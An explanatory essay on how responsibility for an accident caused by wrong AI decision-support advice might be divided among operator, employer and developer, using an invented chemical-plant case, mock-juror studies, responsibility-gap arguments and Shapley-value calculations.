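The survey came from TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment and has some interest in showing that employers need to do more. It covered documents written in advance, whereas the operator at the invented plant had to respond to an alarm within ten minutes. Workers might judge that operator differently from an office employee who passed on a bad procedure. They may also be less inclined than jurors to blame a fellow worker.

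### The operator's double bind

When an operator disagrees with the AI, people can blame them for following wrong advice without checking it, or for ignoring advice that turns out to be right. The table shows all four outcomes at a plant like the invented one.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator followed it | The fault gets fixed, and nobody investigates. | An accident happens. The operator can say that the system is usually right and that colleagues would have done the same. |
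| The operator rejected it | An accident happens. The log contains advice that would have prevented it. | The operator prevents an accident. Managers may never notice, or may see only that someone overrode the system. |

In Bernstein's brain case, nearly 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI, compared with 50% against one who had agreed with an incorrect AI. An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to agree with the AI.

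Suppose the operator thinks the AI is wrong with probability *p*, both mistakes would do the same harm, and the victim is equally likely to sue. Using the mock jurors' figures, following the AI carries less risk of blame when:

0.50 × p < 0.75 × (1 − p), or p < 0.60

An operator concerned only with safety would reject the AI's advice once it was more than 50% likely to be wrong, while one concerned only with avoiding blame would wait until 60%. The two aims therefore conflict only between those thresholds, and outside that range the safer choice also attracts less blame.

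Reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result nearly removes the conflict. If 53% of jurors would blame a radiologist who did this when the AI was correct, the threshold falls from 60% to about 51%. This estimate combines figures from two experiments and assumes that reading twice wouldn't change how jurors judge a radiologist who followed wrong advice.

Radiologists probably have a stronger incentive to agree with AI than this calculation suggests. A radiologist who wrongly agrees that a scan is abnormal may only send the patient for an unnecessary test, which patients seldom sue over, but one who wrongly disagrees may miss a brain bleed. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," said Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors. He argues that when radiologists agree for this reason, patients face anxiety, discomfort and higher bills.

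### Whether operators act on the threat of blame

Defensive practice means making decisions to avoid blame rather than to get the best result. These experiments measured the judgments of jurors, workers and the public, so none of them tested it. Baird's remark is an opinion about what radiologists have reason to do.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a survey of European radiologists, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI knows that a lawyer could later see the disagreement.

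But having a motive to avoid blame doesn't mean that people act on it. The medical students who followed false alerts while prescribing drugs for fictional patients had no lawsuit to fear, so workers who agree with an AI aren't necessarily trying to protect themselves. Fear of blame could also make operators check more carefully. Bengio and colleagues' review found that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are for their decisions.

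Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by calculating what a jury would think. They expect legal risk to affect doctors more indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. For example, a hospital might require doctors to write an explanation whenever they overrule the AI, but not when they accept its advice. Busy doctors could then learn to agree with the AI without thinking about lawsuits.

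An employer could test for defensive practice in a simulator by telling half of its operators that managers will review every decision after an accident. If those operators became more careful, they would accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. If they became defensive, they would probably accept advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Defensive practice isn't always harmful. An operator at the invented plant who worried about blame could ask for a pump-house gauge reading at every alarm. With little effort, this would protect the operator and catch the cooling failure. A radiologist's extra scan also protects the radiologist, but it puts the patient through another test and possibly treatment they don't need.

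## How responsibility should be divided

Experiments with mock jurors show whom people tend to blame, but not whom they should blame. At the invented chemical plant, serious arguments support holding the operator, the employer or the developer responsible for the contractor's injury. Another argument is that none of them deserves blame and the contractor should get compensation anyway. These positions conflict less than they seem, because some are mainly about who deserves blame, while others are about who should pay or who could prevent the next accident.

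### Holding the operator responsible

The operator decided to cut the feed and leave the standby pump off, and nobody else could have stopped the accident at that moment. Making one person clearly responsible may also keep people from assuming that somebody else has checked. Aviation has long worked this way. As Elish notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), a US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. Courts have consistently upheld this, although autopilots now do much of the flying.

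Matthias describes a more general argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, which lets the operator predict and control it. An operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

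The main problem with this position is that people can have the final say without having much control. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes a person's role responsibility, which is the duties assigned to them, from their causal responsibility, which is how much they influence the outcome. At the invented plant, the operator's role was to judge the AI's diagnosis, but the screen and the AI relied on the same frozen sensor.

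A defender of the position could reply that the operator also had a radio, and that control includes the ability to get better evidence. This reply is convincing when the operator knows what evidence to look for and has time to get it, as with Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, who only had to look at the road. It is much weaker for the plant's operator, who had no guidance on what evidence to look for.

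### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Elish argues that people often blame the nearest operator for failures that the operator had little power to prevent. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than a third of the uranium core melted. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to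 shut down the reactor. Early headlines still attributed the accident to "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again.

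According to Elish, certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under these rules, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Elish argues that the operators in both accidents received more of the blame than their limited control justified. She doesn't deny that they made serious mistakes, but a critic could object that her idea could excuse almost anyone who works with a machine. Her claim is also hard to test without a way to measure blame and control. She chose the two accidents because they fit the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

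Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the problem came to light only after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing it. The workers in Tilo's survey also mostly blamed managers and safety staff for an unreviewed AI error.

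Even an operator who is at fault can take more than their share of the blame. Investigators of the Uber crash faulted the company as well as Vasquez, but only she faced criminal charges. Operators could also take too much of the blame in civil cases, because an AI system can't pay damages and a court has to assign the system's share to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, considers how part of that share can fall on the user or even the victim.

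### Making the employer pay

The employer at the invented plant decided how many people work at night, what else they have to do and which checks the procedures require. It also benefits from an AI that speeds up diagnosis. If it has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to change these conditions for every future shift.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an individual to accept an AI's output without much scrutiny. He also describes his own research, in which people who had come to rely on an AI became worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article is about government offices and gives few details of the experiments, so it is weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a control room.

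If working conditions matter this much, punishing one operator will do little to help the next, who will face the same night shift. The Straits Times column on human oversight similarly argues that blaming whoever made the final decision may be unfair and may not lead to structural remedies.

Employers can find out how often their operators follow wrong AI advice even if they didn't build the AI and can't inspect its code, so those limits are a weak objection to holding them responsible. The objection is stronger for a small clinic that buys a standard product and has no simulator, few staff and little bargaining power. But even a small clinic usually decides how many patients each doctor sees in an hour.

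Another objection is that operators may become careless if the employer always pays. But an employer can retrain or discipline a careless operator without making that person pay for a $1 million injury.

### Making the developer pay

The developer decided that a single flow sensor was enough to diagnose cooling faults. It is in the best position to learn how the system fails because it has the original test results and can collect error reports from every plant that uses the product. A better display would protect all of those plants. The developer can also spread the cost of accidents across its customers by raising the price.

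Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system autonomous can hide such choices. They write mainly about AI agents that act by themselves. If an agent deletes a company's live software, it does so because someone gave it permission, designed its training and authorized its use. Similarly, the diagnosis of excess feed at the plant came from decisions about sensors, testing and design.

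However, the developer can't see how tired the operator is or stop an employer from leaving one person to handle the alarms. If the developer had to pay for every accident, it might fill the screen with warnings that help it in court but operators learn to ignore. It might also stop selling to dangerous plants, which could do harm overall, since the invented AI roughly halved total operator errors in the employer's test.

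These are good reasons not to hold the developer responsible for everything, but it should still answer for the choices it controls, such as how many sensors each diagnosis uses.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Matthias argues that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap. His argument has four main steps:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives.
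2. A machine that keeps learning in use can change its behavior in ways that its manufacturer can't predict.
3. The operator often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has more information than the operator.
4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is an office elevator that learns from traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Another, closer to decision support, is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. A patient wrongly told they have cancer has been harmed, but Matthias thinks the programmer made the right choice and can't justly be blamed if users know the system's limits. Requiring an expert to verify every diagnosis would defeat the system's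 purpose, because it is meant for places that have no expert.

Medsker and Virmani's criticism also applies here, because an explanation based only on the machine's behavior leaves out the people who designed and installed it. A developer can know that about 5 in 100 diagnoses will be wrong without knowing which ones. Matthias replies to this kind of argument that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks they understand only statistically. A speeding driver, for example, is responsible for the risk of hitting someone, even without knowing whom they will hit or whether they will hit anyone.

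The gap is probably smaller for decision support than for the machines Matthias mainly describes, because a person still makes the decision and can often get other evidence. The invented accident also didn't involve a machine that had learned something unexpected on its own. Still, an accident could happen in which the operator, employer and developer all took reasonable care but the AI was wrong anyway.

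An injured person needs money in those cases too. Matthias points out that society already spreads the cost of some blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Workers' compensation usually pays injured employees regardless of fault, and New Zealand has a public scheme that does the same for most accidental injuries. A no-fault fund for AI accidents could collect money from developers and employers and pay victims directly. The contractor would then receive compensation sooner, without having to prove that the AI was defective or the operator careless.

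The objections to such schemes are old. In his introduction to a 2022 French reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economist Bruno Deffains recounts the debate over whether French law should make people liable without fault, which some feared would leave the law of liability without a moral foundation. He also discusses American cases in which several companies sold the same harmful product and courts divided the damages by market share. He writes that this can work as a kind of insurance but doesn't ensure that companies take the best precautions.

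A fund that charged every plant the same fee would have that weakness, but a fund or private insurer could charge according to risk. Suppose one uncorrected AI mistake in 100 injures someone, at a cost of $1 million. The invented plant lets three mistakes through each year, so its expected cost is $30,000. If it reduced its operators' error rate from 60% to 25% in cases where the AI is wrong, it would let through 1.25 mistakes a year, and its expected cost would fall to $12,500. Its premium could then fall by up to $17,500 a year.

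This would work only if the insurer could measure the risk. Serious accidents are rare, so an insurer might reward things that are easy to count, such as training certificates, even if they do little to improve safety. Insurance also doesn't settle who was to blame. A regulator could still suspend an operator's license or prosecute a company after the insurer had paid the contractor.

### Where the positions really differ

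| | Operator | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew what the screen showed, but not that the AI used the same sensor | Could have tested how staff respond to wrong advice | Knew which diagnoses depended on one sensor |
| Control | Could ask for a gauge reading | Could change staffing, time and procedures | Could change the sensors, the design and the display |
| Deterrence: what paying would encourage | More checking, or defensive decisions | Better staffing and testing | Better design, or more warnings |
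| Compensation: ability to pay $1 million | Very unlikely | Likely, if insured | Likely, unless small or bankrupt |

Blame depends mostly on knowledge and control. Disagreements about knowledge are often about whether to judge someone by what they knew or by what they should have known. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. We still blame the driver, because the belief is unacceptable. By the same reasoning, an employer or developer shouldn't escape blame by never testing the system.

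The disagreement about control is over how hard it must be to prevent an accident before we excuse someone for not doing so. Friedenberg and Halpern build on a formula that includes this cost:

blame = reduction in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The alternative that gives the highest result determines the degree of blame. *N* sets how much the cost matters, and choosing it is a moral judgment. A larger *N* makes cost a weaker excuse. Suppose *N* is 100 and asking for a gauge reading would reduce the probability of an accident by 0.30 at a cost of 2. The formula gives 0.30 × 0.98, or about 0.29. Shutting down the reactor might reduce the probability by 0.60 but cost 90, which gives 0.06. The operator would therefore deserve much more blame for not asking for a reading than for not shutting down the reactor.

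Deterrence depends on how people respond to the threat of paying, and there is little direct evidence of how operators, employers or developers respond when decision support is involved. Compensation depends mostly on who has money or insurance. Someone could therefore believe, without contradiction, that the operator made a blameworthy mistake, that the employer should pay the contractor immediately, and that the developer should later reimburse the employer for part of the payment.

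### Measuring how much the operator influenced the decision

Douer and Meyer developed a measure of causal responsibility that could help test the claim that operators have less control than their role suggests. In its simplest form, it compares the system's advice, *Y*, with the action that follows, *Z*:

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals the negative sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. H(Z) is the uncertainty about what the operator will do before the AI's advice is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's share is 0 if the advice always determines the action and 1 if the advice has no bearing on it.

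Suppose an AI recommends cutting the feed half the time and starting the pump the other half. Before you see its advice, you have one bit of uncertainty about the operator's action, the same as for a coin toss. If the operator follows each recommendation 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain after you see the advice, so the operator's share of the responsibility is 47%. If the operator follows each one 99% of the time, the share is 8%.

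Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that recommends targets but can't attack without a person's approval. They assume that the person is rational, knows how good the system is and has independent information. If the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from harmless objects, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%. They conclude that requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee meaningful human control.

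*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in an experiment. Sixty students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the height of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green signal showed what an automated system had concluded. For half of the students, good and defective products were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

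| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with low accuracy used the accurate system. These students had much more influence than the model predicted, and this influence made their decisions worse. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the signal every time.

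An operator's measured share of influence can't serve as a measure of blame. An operator who accepts every recommendation without reading it has a share of 0, while one who overrules the AI at random has a high share. The measure also averages over many decisions, so it doesn't show who caused a particular accident. And because it divides influence only between the person and the machine, a court can't use it to decide whether the employer or the developer is responsible.

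The predicted share is more useful to someone setting up the work. If it is close to 0, the employer shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard or treat them as the main culprit after an accident.

### Dividing the plant's accident by Shapley value

Another approach starts from the precautions that each party failed to take. Suppose the developer should have displayed which sensor the diagnosis relied on and how long its reading had stayed the same. The employer should have had a shift supervisor join the operator whenever several alarms went off together. The employer then estimates how often operators would fail when the AI is wrong:

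| Precautions taken | Probability of an operator error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Developer's only | 0.45 |
| Employer's only | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.25 |

All four figures are invented, and the first is the error rate from the employer's test. Together, the two omissions raise the probability of an error by 0.35, from 0.25 to 0.60. The precautions overlap, because a supervisor would sometimes catch a mistake that the better display would also have exposed. The credit each precaution gets therefore depends on which one you add first.

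The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies how groups share gains and costs, deals with this by averaging over all possible orders. Friedenberg and Halpern show that it is the only way to divide a group's blame among its members that meets several conditions they consider desirable. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses the same kind of average to divide responsibility among agents that have violated a safety constraint. With two parties, there are only two orders:

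| Order | Reduction from the developer's precaution | Reduction from the employer's precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 |
| Employer first | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.225 |

Dividing each average by the excess of 0.35 gives shares of 36% for the developer and 64% for the employer. If they together owed the contractor $1 million, the developer would pay about $357,000 and the employer about $643,000. The operator broke no rule, so the operator's share is zero.

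The calculation also leaves a probability of 0.25 that is not due to anyone failing to take a precaution. A no-fault fund could cover this kind of risk, although a court that found the two companies liable would normally make them pay the full damages.

Now change one fact. Suppose the employer had written a rule requiring a gauge reading whenever several alarms go off together, and the operator skipped it. A rule that the operator ignores has no effect, so the four earlier probabilities stay the same. Four more are needed for cases in which the operator makes the check:

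| Precautions taken | Probability of an operator error |
|---|---|
| Operator's only | 0.30 |
| Operator's and developer's | 0.20 |
| Operator's and employer's | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.15 |

The excess is now 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Three parties can be ordered in six ways, and the next table shows how much each party's precaution reduces the probability in each order.

| Order | Developer | Employer | Operator |
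|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, employer, operator | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Developer, operator, employer | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Employer, developer, operator | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Employer, operator, developer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Operator, developer, employer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Operator, employer, developer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Share of the excess | 22% | 33% | 44% |

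The averages matter because simpler methods give shares that don't sum to 0.45. Counting only what each party's precaution would have added after the other two gives a total of 0.20, while counting what each precaution would have done alone gives 0.70. The developer's and employer's shares are smaller than before, although neither behaved differently, because the gauge reading would have caught many of the same mistakes as their precautions.

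### Why the percentages don't settle the matter

These percentages depend on probabilities that are rarely known precisely. If the employer measured the effect of the developer's display in 100 simulated alarms with wrong advice and found an error rate of 0.45, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. With the other figures unchanged, the developer's share in the two-party case could then range from 21% to 50%. Estimating all eight probabilities in the three-party case would take hundreds of simulated alarms.

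The probabilities are also averages over many kinds of fault. On the night of the accident, a gauge reading requested in time would almost certainly have revealed the cooling failure, but the operator might have overlooked a message about the sensor. An investigator would need to simulate that night's fault to get a closer estimate for this accident.

Causal contribution also differs from fault. In the first version of the accident, no rule required a gauge reading, so the calculation ignored it. But the contractor could argue that the employer should have written such a rule. If operators would have followed it, the missing reading becomes the employer's omission, and the same eight probabilities give the developer 22% and the employer 78%, which includes the operator's entire 44%. The result depends most on who had the duty to make sure that someone read the gauge, which the calculation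 can't show.

It also does not show why a precaution was missing. An operator working alone may have skipped the required check because too many alarms needed attention, in which case the employer's staffing partly caused the omission. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a related objection, that Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task. The paper also argues that a fair method should consider what each party could be expected to know.

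A weighted Shapley value can take some account of fault. In the two-party case, the developer's precaution alone would reduce the probability by 0.15 and the employer's alone by 0.25, but both together would reduce it by only 0.35, so they overlap by 0.05. The ordinary Shapley value splits this overlap equally, while a weighted one can split it according to how badly each party behaved. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) shows that weighted Shapley values give acceptable judgments, meaning ones that no group of wrongdoers can object to. The developer's share at the plant would stay between 29% and 43% whatever the weights, because its precaution would have reduced the probability by 0.10 if the employer had also been careful and by 0.15 if not.

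Courts don't calculate blame this way. Ferey and Dehez argue that a weighted Shapley value matches a two-step method in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. But they also observe that courts don't always follow clear and consistent principles. According to Deffains, French courts divide damages by how serious each wrongdoer's fault was and how much it contributed to the harm, which leaves judges plenty of discretion. The jury in the Tesla case didn't have to show how it arrived at 67% and 33%.

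An employer and a developer could still use the calculation when they negotiate a contract. They would have to agree on each side's precautions and test how well those precautions work, and they might discover before an accident that nobody had made the gauge reading part of the procedure.
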